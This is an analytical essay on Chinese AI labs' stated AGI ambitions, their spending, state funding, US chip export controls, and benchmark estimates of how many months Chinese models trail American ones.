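The summit on 10 January 2026 is the best record of what these people say to one another. Tsinghua University and Z.ai hosted it, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of the discussion. Tang, Yang and Yao spoke, as did Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek did not attend, apparently because it was busy with a new model.

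Tang warned the audience against thinking that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said "our gap might still be widening", reasoning that most American models are closed, so open releases allow only a partial comparison. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* gives a milder version, in which the gap "may not have narrowed". The difference matters to anyone using the remark to predict who will win, but in both translations Tang thought the Chinese side was overestimating its progress.

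The moderator, Li Guangmi, then asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this a dangerous question. When pressed for a number, he said 20% and added that this was already very optimistic. Yao thought the probability was "quite high", because Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever others discover and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was also hopeful, especially about consumer products. He noted that although the internet began in America, China later produced WeChat.

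They were answering a question about companies, not about AGI. Lin could think China has a one-in-five chance of leading the industry and still think AGI is thirty years away. He described AGI fairly modestly, as an agent that can solve a problem the user could not get help with anywhere else.

They agreed more about what held them back. Lin estimated that American companies had 10 to 100 times as much compute overall. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research, while serving customers used up most of what his team had. Yao hoped China would learn to make its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. He also complained that Chinese businesses pay less for software than American ones, so many Chinese teams building AI for companies have to look for customers abroad.

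Yao thought attitudes mattered even more, because Chinese researchers prefer problems they know have solutions. Once someone else had shown that pre-training worked, he said, Chinese teams were confident of mastering it within months, but far fewer people wanted to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether success is possible. He thought the next major new approach would most likely come from OpenAI. Tang was more hopeful about younger researchers, who he thought were willing to take real risks.

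If Yao is right, an American slowdown would hold Chinese labs back even without distillation, because they would have fewer proven ideas to follow. But it would not hold back every lab. Liang told his investors that DeepSeek's work on continual learning needs ideas and very few chips. A lab doing that kind of research could continue during an American slowdown, and might even succeed first.

The speakers said little about danger. Lin worried more about agents doing the wrong thing than about what models say, and compared training agents to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. Zhang Bo, a respected senior figure in Chinese AI who gave the closing speech, thought company leaders might not need to think about conscious machines yet.

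### Are most firms racing for something else?

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, published in 2026, argues that Chinese AI companies are playing a different game from American ones. They talk less about AGI, with exceptions such as Liang and Wu, and compete on three other things:

- **Efficiency.** With fewer chips, Chinese labs have worked hard to get more out of each one. DeepSeek uses a form of attention that lets a model process text with less computation. Alibaba and Moonshot store the numbers inside their models at lower precision, so that they take up less memory.
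- **Adoption.** Open-weight models attract developers around the world, to whom the companies can then sell cloud computing and support.
- **Physical integration.** Chinese firms are putting AI into cars, phones, glasses, delivery vehicles and humanoid robots, helped by the country's ability to manufacture cheaply at scale.

Brookings attributes this partly to American export controls and smaller budgets, and partly to government policy that rewards adoption.

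This describes Chinese products well, but it is less convincing about goals. A lab that badly wants AGI but is short of chips has to be efficient, so a focus on efficiency is compatible with pursuing AGI. DeepSeek, one of Brookings' main examples of efficiency, is also the company most openly devoted to AGI. There are also more exceptions than Brookings suggests, since Tang, Yang and Yan had all named AGI as a goal before the article appeared.

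Publishing models openly is better evidence for Brookings' view. A company that publishes its best model lets every competitor learn from it, which would make little sense if the company thought the first to build AGI would win everything. In ChinaTalk's reading of the minutes, Liang seems to assume that AGI itself will be open.

Physical integration also partly supports Brookings's view, because the engineers who put an assistant into a phone are not building the next frontier model. But Liang and Wu both think AI will eventually have to deal with the physical world, and Wu considers data from the physical world essential for superintelligence.

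What company leaders say also depends on the occasion. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* reports that the panellists broadly agreed that China was not treating AI as a race centred on AGI. Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy*, which apparently covers the same session, lists the president of Moonshot among the speakers. Moonshot's chief executive thinks that nothing but AGI is worth doing this decade. These views are not necessarily contradictory, because the panel was discussing national policy, but anyone who heard only the panel would get a misleading idea of Moonshot.

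In ChinaTalk's debate, the main disagreement in early 2025 was about whether ambitious Chinese start-ups could get enough money. When the Believer listed the founders' declarations, the Skeptic conceded that some start-ups were ambitious but argued that nobody would fund them sufficiently, because investors wanted quick returns. Li Kaifu's company, 01.AI, had pulled back from building foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products rest. None of the major start-ups was worth more than $3.3 billion, with the possible exception of DeepSeek. The Skeptic was also unimpressed by official support, since the industry ministry's funding for "AGI" grouped it with the metaverse and asked for data centres with just 1,024 AI chips.

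The Skeptic's argument about the government has held up better than the one about investors. In June 2026 DeepSeek closed a round of about $7 billion at a valuation of roughly $52 billion, according to Fan and Li and The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. By then a Chinese founder could raise billions while telling investors that AGI came before profit, though American labs still have far more money.

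### How much the statements are worth

Saying that they are building AGI helps founders attract investors and researchers. This is also true of American founders, so it is no reason to doubt Chinese founders in particular. But almost everything we know about Liang's recent views comes from meetings where he was asking for money.

Saying they were building AGI was less useful to Chinese companies when fewer Chinese investors believed in it. Allen Zhu, a prominent venture capitalist, called AGI's advocates "delusional" around early 2024, and said a year later that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. A founder who talked about AGI to an investor like Zhu in 2024 was probably sincere, or at least wasn't saying what the investor wanted to hear, but the same talk in 2026 is weaker evidence of sincerity.

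Liang's actions also support what he says. He supplied 40% of DeepSeek's first outside round, according to Momentum Works, and the company considered closing its consumer products last year because it put so little effort into them. The investment also let him keep control of the company, which he would want whatever he was building. But neglecting a popular chatbot is hard to explain unless he cares more about research.

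These admissions of weakness are more believable than boasts would be. Soon after Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, Tang said that the gap with America might be growing, which was unlikely to help the company's share price. Lin had nothing obvious to gain from giving a figure of 20%. But complaints about compute can also serve the speakers' interests. Li Guangmi ended the panel by calling for more capital and compute for China's AGI industry, and Tang suggested that the government could help improve conditions for researchers.

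We can't learn much from this about the researchers who work for these men. Afra, who spent five weeks among AI start-ups in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing in August and September 2025, described a "faith gap", in which people constantly talk about AGI but don't believe in it. This impression comes from conversations and could easily be out of date. A survey would be better evidence, but only if it defined AGI and included a question about when respondents expect it. Otherwise, it would lump people who expect Lin's helpful agent together with people who expect Wu's self-improving superintelligence.

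The leaders also don't say when they expect AGI. Wu calls it inevitable, and Liang says it will come gradually. Their statements are therefore good evidence that these companies have AGI as a goal, but much weaker evidence that the leaders think it is near.

### What changed after early 2025

Talk of AGI spread from start-ups to some of China's biggest companies. Afra saw Wu's speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Many Chinese technology bosses had been afraid to offer grand visions in public since 2020, when regulators cancelled Ant Group's stock market listing after a speech by Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. DeepSeek's success made such ambitions respectable again. In July 2026 a Hangzhou newspaper published *梁文锋和哈萨比斯两个为AGI下注的人* ("Liang Wenfeng and Hassabis, two men who bet on AGI") (沈, 2026), which likened Liang to Demis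 Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind. The article approvingly quoted Liang as saying that DeepSeek works only on the main line to AGI (通往AGI的主线).

The leaders also began to talk about AI that builds AI. In September 2025, Wu placed it in a future stage. Four months later, Yao said it was already happening at Anthropic, where Claude had written 95% of the code for one of its own projects, and that the change was gradual rather than sudden. By May 2026, Liang was judging DeepSeek's models by how much they helped to make the next one. If these accounts are right, some Chinese labs are now trying to use AI to build AI, which is what worries Amodei most.

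The reasons they give for building AGI mostly have little to do with beating America. Wu wants to sell AI that does the work people are now paid for, Yang talks about the limits of civilisation, and Liang seems fascinated by the problem itself. These reasons would still apply if American labs slowed down, so the companies would probably keep going. They might not be able to speed up, though. According to Yicai, the state-owned outlet that first reported on the transcript, Liang told investors that computing power was his biggest constraint, and an American slowdown would not by itself give him more.

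## Where Chinese money, chips and staff go

A company's spending on chips is stronger evidence of commitment than its statements, because it could have spent the money on something else. The evidence is still ambiguous, because a company can use the same data centre to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or recommend videos on TikTok, and company accounts rarely separate these uses.

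### What the big companies spend

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned as much as $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, their closest Chinese equivalents, together seem to be spending roughly 15% to 20% as much. The table converts yuan at about 6.7 to the dollar.

| Company | Period | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
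| Alibaba | April to September 2026 | 118 billion yuan ($18 billion) |
| Tencent | April to September 2026 | 134 billion yuan ($20 billion) |
| ByteDance | All of 2026, planned | $30 billion to $70 billion |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | All of 2026, planned | Up to $725 billion |

The first two rows add the second-quarter figures in Huxiu's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) to the third-quarter figures in City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. At that rate, Alibaba and Tencent would spend about $75 billion a year.

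ByteDance does not publish accounts, and estimates of its spending vary widely. In May, Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the company had increased its planned spending, from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. Bloomberg's sources gave a figure of up to US$70 billion, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. The sources warned that the plans were preliminary.

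Rhodium Group, an American research firm, reached a similar result in September. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Rhodium forecast that 13 publicly listed Chinese companies would spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice the 2025 total, and put China's build-out at 15% to 20% of America's. ByteDance is not publicly listed, so Rhodium's total may leave out one of the biggest spenders.

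A team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, argues that comparing the two countries' big technology firms exaggerates the gap in AI spending. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports the team's estimate that total Chinese AI spending will reach $220 billion in 2026, about a quarter of the American $840 billion. The Chinese total includes $60 billion for training and running models, so the comparison is fair only if the American total includes the same costs. Without that $60 billion, Chinese spending would be 19% of the American total.

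Prices distort these comparisons in both directions, because data centres cost much less to build in China but advanced Nvidia chips cost far more. UDN's *屋漏偏逢連夜雨 紐時：大陸發展AI雄心正遭遇資金困境* relays a New York Times report that sellers on a Chinese second-hand site were asking almost $3 million for an Nvidia server, about eight times the American price. Comparing computing power avoids this problem. The same report cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that by June 2026 American companies had computing power equivalent to 20 million Nvidia H100 chips and Chinese companies had the equivalent of 2.6 million, or 13% of the American total.

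Relative to revenue, though, some Chinese companies are spending as much on AI as American ones. City News Service calculates that Tencent and Google each put roughly 40% of their third-quarter revenue into AI infrastructure. That left Tencent with a free cash flow (the cash remaining after running costs and investment) of minus 69 billion yuan for the quarter, while Alibaba's was minus 34.5 billion. Tencent had already cut its share buybacks by a third in the first half of the year, according to Huxiu.

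It is less clear that they are doing this for AGI. The Huxiu article estimates that at least 80% of the two companies' capital spending goes on AI, but Alibaba told investors that it was building to meet customer demand. Tencent counts AI spending much more narrowly, reporting 18 billion yuan in 2025 and plans to double that in 2026, according to CIW's *Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu Q4 earnings reveal what AI ambition costs* (2026). Even the doubled figure is less than half of Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter alone, so it presumably leaves out most of the data centres.

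The best estimate of how much of China's computing power goes to training comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April. It adds up the work that Chinese AI systems do, from chatbots to surveillance, and estimates that running them would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle much of the time, so it divides by 55% to get 431,000 installed chips. It estimates that training needs another 128,000, or 23% of the combined total. The article acknowledges a good deal of guesswork, and its training figure covers every kind of model, so the share for frontier models must be smaller. Without a similar estimate for the United States, we can't tell whether China's overall training share is unusually low.

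### What the state pays for

Chinese government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over the past decade, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford. AI firms reportedly received $184 billion from such funds between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year. Local governments manage many of the funds, including in poorer regions, and the funds tend to choose firms that have produced less software than those private investors choose. A government trying to build the world's best model would probably concentrate its money on a few leading labs instead.

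The other programmes are similarly broad:

- **A start-up fund.** RAND describes an $8.2 billion state-led fund for AI start-ups.
- **Subsidised compute.** Firms can get vouchers towards the cost of computing power, and a national network is meant to pool capacity from public and private data centres. RAND thinks the state allocates AI chips inefficiently.
- **Bank lending.** The Bank of China's 2025 programme for AI and other industries comes to about $28 billion a year. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) treats state banks as one of four main sources of finance for AI and related technology, along with companies, government budgets, and share markets and state-backed funds.

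MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* reports that the state gives its heaviest support to semiconductors and leaves software frameworks for building models to the big technology firms. Money for chip factories could greatly help Chinese labs in the long run, but it doesn't help them train models this year. There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of state money that reaches frontier training, though this pattern suggests it is small.

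There is also no visible national AGI project. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records of generative AI models that companies had filed with Chinese regulators by November 2025, and concluded that the industry was a free-for-all. The registry would not show a secret project, since it covers only models offered to the public. But funding is also spread across many companies. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* compares it to the funding of solar panels and electric cars, where the state also financed many new ventures. The article warns that capital is arriving faster than the industry can absorb it.

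The state's minority stake in DeepSeek is the closest China comes to a national AGI project, and it would give the state a starting point if it ever decided to pursue one.

### The specialist firms and their researchers

The companies that talk most about AGI bring in much less money than their American rivals. Rhodium estimated that all China's AI models together brought in about $10.7 billion a year. Its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic were $40 billion and $65 billion, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). Among the Chinese specialists, Z.ai told investors that it was earning about $1.8 billion a year, while Rhodium put Moonshot at $1 billion, MiniMax at $800 million and DeepSeek at $500 million, according to Finance.ua's *Усі китайські ШІ-компанії разом заробляють у 10 разів менше*. These are annual rates extrapolated from a recent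 month, so they overstate what fast-growing companies earned over the past year. Z.ai's rate grew twentyfold between January and August.

Z.ai's revenue more than doubled in 2025, but it lost almost $700 million, according to Antena 3's *Nici măcar giganţii AI ai Chinei nu-şi dau seama*, which cites the New York Times. When it listed in Hong Kong, it said it would use most of the proceeds to improve its models, chiefly by buying chips. Within weeks it was looking for partners who would share their computing power. This suggests that Z.ai wants better models more than profits, although it also needs better models to win customers.

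Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 9 billion yuan in 2025, according to World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*. By late November, however, shares in Z.ai and MiniMax, both listed in Hong Kong, had fallen to around a tenth of their highs, so raising money by selling shares would now mean giving up a much larger part of the company. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion from its listing, about three times what the four Chinese firms had raised in those eight months.

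According to Stan, DeepSeek's founder Liang said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects the finance shortage to be "probably more decisive" than the chip shortage in the long run. The two shortages aggravate each other, because chip scarcity raises the price labs pay for each chip.

Hiring is a useful check because export controls don't restrict it. DeepSeek reportedly planned to at least double the size of its departments in 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba have attracted researchers back from American labs, as Tencent did with Yao Shunyu. This suggests that the companies want to do more research. But DeepSeek started small, and a few famous returns are little evidence of how many researchers are moving in each direction. It's also unclear from hiring alone what the new staff will work on, especially at companies with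 large advertising, shopping and video businesses.

### What the chip controls allow

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. It still bars Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin families, but in January 2026 it began to license the H200, which is two generations behind Rubin. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included a 25% tariff, testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China of half the quantity sold to American customers. The US government approved ten Chinese companies as buyers.

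Few of these chips reached Chinese data centres, because Beijing was keeping them out. By November about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because the government would not approve large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use Nvidia chips only for training and to run their models on Chinese ones. Meanwhile, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow.

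An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100. If Epoch's estimate that China has 2.6 million H100-equivalents is right, the H200s in Hong Kong would increase China's computing power by nearly a quarter. Beijing gave up that increase to protect its own chip industry, which strengthens Chan's argument that China isn't racing to AGI.

The opportunity may now have passed. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason.

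Chinese companies could also use advanced chips by renting them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to China. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s, which is tiny by the standards of frontier training.

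Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers models that someone else trains on such chips and supplies to a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips to choose videos for TikTok.

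Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The size of the setback depends on whether the rule survives and whether anyone can enforce it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to give it the power it now claims. Smuggling is also a problem. The Indian Express describes a recent study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

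Domestic suppliers can't yet meet Chinese AI companies' demand for chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are putting more into chips of their own design. But Chinese factories have limited capacity, and American rules restrict what Chinese designers can order from advanced factories abroad. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Training models on Chinese chips is especially difficult. RAND found in June 2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware, though that number has probably grown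 since.

### Anthropic's case for tighter controls, and a reply

Anthropic cites the Huawei figures in *2028*, its May 2026 paper, as part of its case for stricter chip controls. The paper imagines two versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls, disrupted distillation and sped up the adoption of AI in democracies. In that version, democracies have a commanding lead in AI and set the rules for it. In the second, the United States has done none of this, and Chinese labs, using American chips, have caught up with their rivals or even overtaken them.

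Anthropic thinks Chinese researchers are good enough to compete and are held back mainly by a lack of chips. It doesn't expect them to make up for this with better methods, because finding those takes many experiments, which also require chips. As AI systems do more of the research, a lab with more compute will be able to run more of them, so its advantage should grow. Anthropic believes that acting now could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It adds that a large lead would reduce the pressure on American labs to release models without proper precautions and make China more willing to talk about safety.

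Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with the companies it wants to restrict, and they sell their models for a fraction of its prices. The argument may still be right, and Chinese executives' complaints about compute support it. But the claim that more chips would produce a lead of one or two years is a forecast, and the two scenarios leave out plausible outcomes in between, such as strict controls producing a lead of only six months.

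Critics argue that export controls strengthen the Chinese chip industry by giving it customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, made this case for months, and his commercial interest was at least as strong as Anthropic's. RAND, which does not sell chips, partly agreed. It judged that controls were important for slowing China down but unlikely to halt its progress, and that they would probably strengthen parts of its chip industry.

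The 2027 plans of Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance show that the critics are right that restrictions push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. All three were moving money to these chips within weeks of the new restrictions. But Beijing was already pushing companies towards domestic suppliers when American chips were for sale. This and the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong count against the view, which critics often assume, that China would have stayed dependent on Nvidia if America had kept selling. Anthropic's case is stronger for the next year or two, since a Chinese factory that cannot meet demand today will not catch up with Nvidia by 2028, but the critics' argument matters more the longer the contest lasts.

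### What a small budget can mean

Low spending could mean that China isn't very interested in AGI, or that it is interested but can't get the chips. The second explanation fits the companies' behavior better. They have spent enough to push their cash flow negative, paid several times the normal price for restricted hardware, and ordered millions of inferior cards. Customer demand explains some of this, since companies also need chips to run ordinary chatbots. But a company with little interest in the frontier would be content to serve its customers with older models and cheaper chips, and DeepSeek and Z.ai show little sign of that.

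Weak commitment better explains the government's behavior, since the government kept out Nvidia's H200 chips and spread its venture funds across the provinces instead of directing them to the leading labs.

These explanations lead to different predictions about an American slowdown. A company that spends little because it doesn't care about AGI would keep doing so, while one that is short of chips would expand as soon as it could get more, whether from Huawei, from smugglers or because Beijing allowed more imports. Chinese labs would have little time to expand during a pause of a few months, but domestic chip production could grow a great deal over several years, so their current budgets are a poor guide to what they would do in a long pause.

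## How close Chinese models are, and how much they depend on American ones

Chinese companies have about an eighth of the computing power that American companies have, yet in most careful tests their best models are only four to eight months behind the best American ones. They have stayed this close partly through their own inventions and partly by learning from American labs. How much they rely on American labs affects how much an American slowdown would slow China too.

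### The measurements

Researchers usually measure the American lead by finding the first American model that performed as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

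The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and Z.ai's model two months later, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier, for hacking skills alone, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The most recent results on particular skills are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

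| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
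| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The leading open-weight models of 2026 were mostly Chinese, so figures for open models are a fair guide to how far Chinese models lag. They may slightly overstate the gap, because some Chinese labs now seem to keep their best models closed, as Anthropic noted in May.

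CAISI's method, which comes from school testing, treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then checked when American models had first reached DeepSeek's level. On the resulting scale, a 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

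### Why the figures differ

According to DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90%, one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw the results. It also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

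GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On high-school competition mathematics, it matched Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic had released it only to selected partners. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

Developers can train their models on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks, which raises their scores more than it improves their other work. Many public tests have also become too easy to separate the best models, since a model that scores 97% on a mathematics test might be slightly or much better than one that scores 95%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that private tests can overstate the gap,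 because the outside companies that host open models for these tests sometimes run them badly. CAISI avoided that problem by hosting the models itself.

The lag also varies by skill. UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI couldn't tell whether it stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it was worse at planning over many steps.

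People often quote estimates for one skill as if they applied to AI in general. Amodei's figure of six to 12 months, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July, dates from May and covers only the most dangerous hacking capabilities.

The lag is measured between release dates, but labs finish models before they release them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. It estimates that Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after training ended, assuming that the company finished the underlying Mythos model in mid-February. If Chinese labs released their models immediately, a 114-day delay would add almost four months to the American lead. They presumably take some time too, so the true addition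 is smaller.

Even an accurate estimate of the lag in months can hide a large gap in ability, because the frontier advances in jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with earlier American models on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level, but Fable 5 had just scored 60. The 3.4-month lag does not mean that Z.ai would reach 60 in another 3.4 months.

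Chinese state media prefer to give the gap as a percentage. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. This is probably the same kind of measure as the 2.7% gap reported by Stanford's AI Index, which *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites. The 2.7% figure came from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March the best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. These ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means very little. Under the formula used for chess ratings, a 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small gap, but voters mostly ask ordinary questions, on which the best models give similar answers.

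### Kimi K3 and the months after it

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, was the strongest evidence that China had caught up. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only those two models, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Gordon's *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026) reports that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this good for at least another six months.

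A week later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which was much less flattering. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

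Those results cover only hacking, and the institutes called them preliminary, so they don't show K3 was far behind at everything. But the claim of parity relied heavily on public benchmarks and voters' preferences. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own combination of four agent benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

They also argue that open models are catching up faster. They divide recent AI into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. They say this time halves with every era, but their figures show a smaller drop between the last two. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, then 4.8 months to match one early agentic model and six months to match another. That is a reduction of between 29% and 44%, based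 on a handful of models that the analysts chose themselves. These times are also weak evidence of how far open models are from the current frontier, which had advanced by the time each one caught up.

The American lead seems to have grown since the summer. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Artificial Analysis had revised its index since June, so this 18-point gap is not directly comparable with the nine-point gap between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2. Ahmed thinks export controls, immature Chinese chips and stronger defences against distillation could increase the Chinese models' lag to nine months. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

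This evidence best supports an American lead of six to eight months. The Asia Society's estimate of two to three months looks too low because it is hard to reconcile with any test on tasks that the models hadn't seen. If the lead is seven months, American labs would lose it after 14 months at half speed, even if Chinese labs learned nothing from them.

### How Chinese labs learn from American ones

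ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to reduce wind resistance. It calls this "drafting" rather than "distillation", a term people use loosely for several different things. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the fullest assessment of the separate ways of drafting, and examines whether any of them could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute.

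Chinese labs build on research that American labs have published. Google published the Transformer, the design underlying almost all current language models, and much of the early research on how models improve with scale was also public. Published research improves Chinese models but does little to narrow the gap with American ones, because American labs benefit from it too. They read Chinese papers and can examine Chinese open-weight models. American labs also publish less than they once did about how they train their best models, so Chinese labs probably gain less from published research now.

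As Yao Shunyu said at AGI-Next, Chinese teams move quickly once someone else has shown that an idea works. This can happen even if the first lab keeps its method secret. With little public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs followed within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a tenth of the computation used for o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess.

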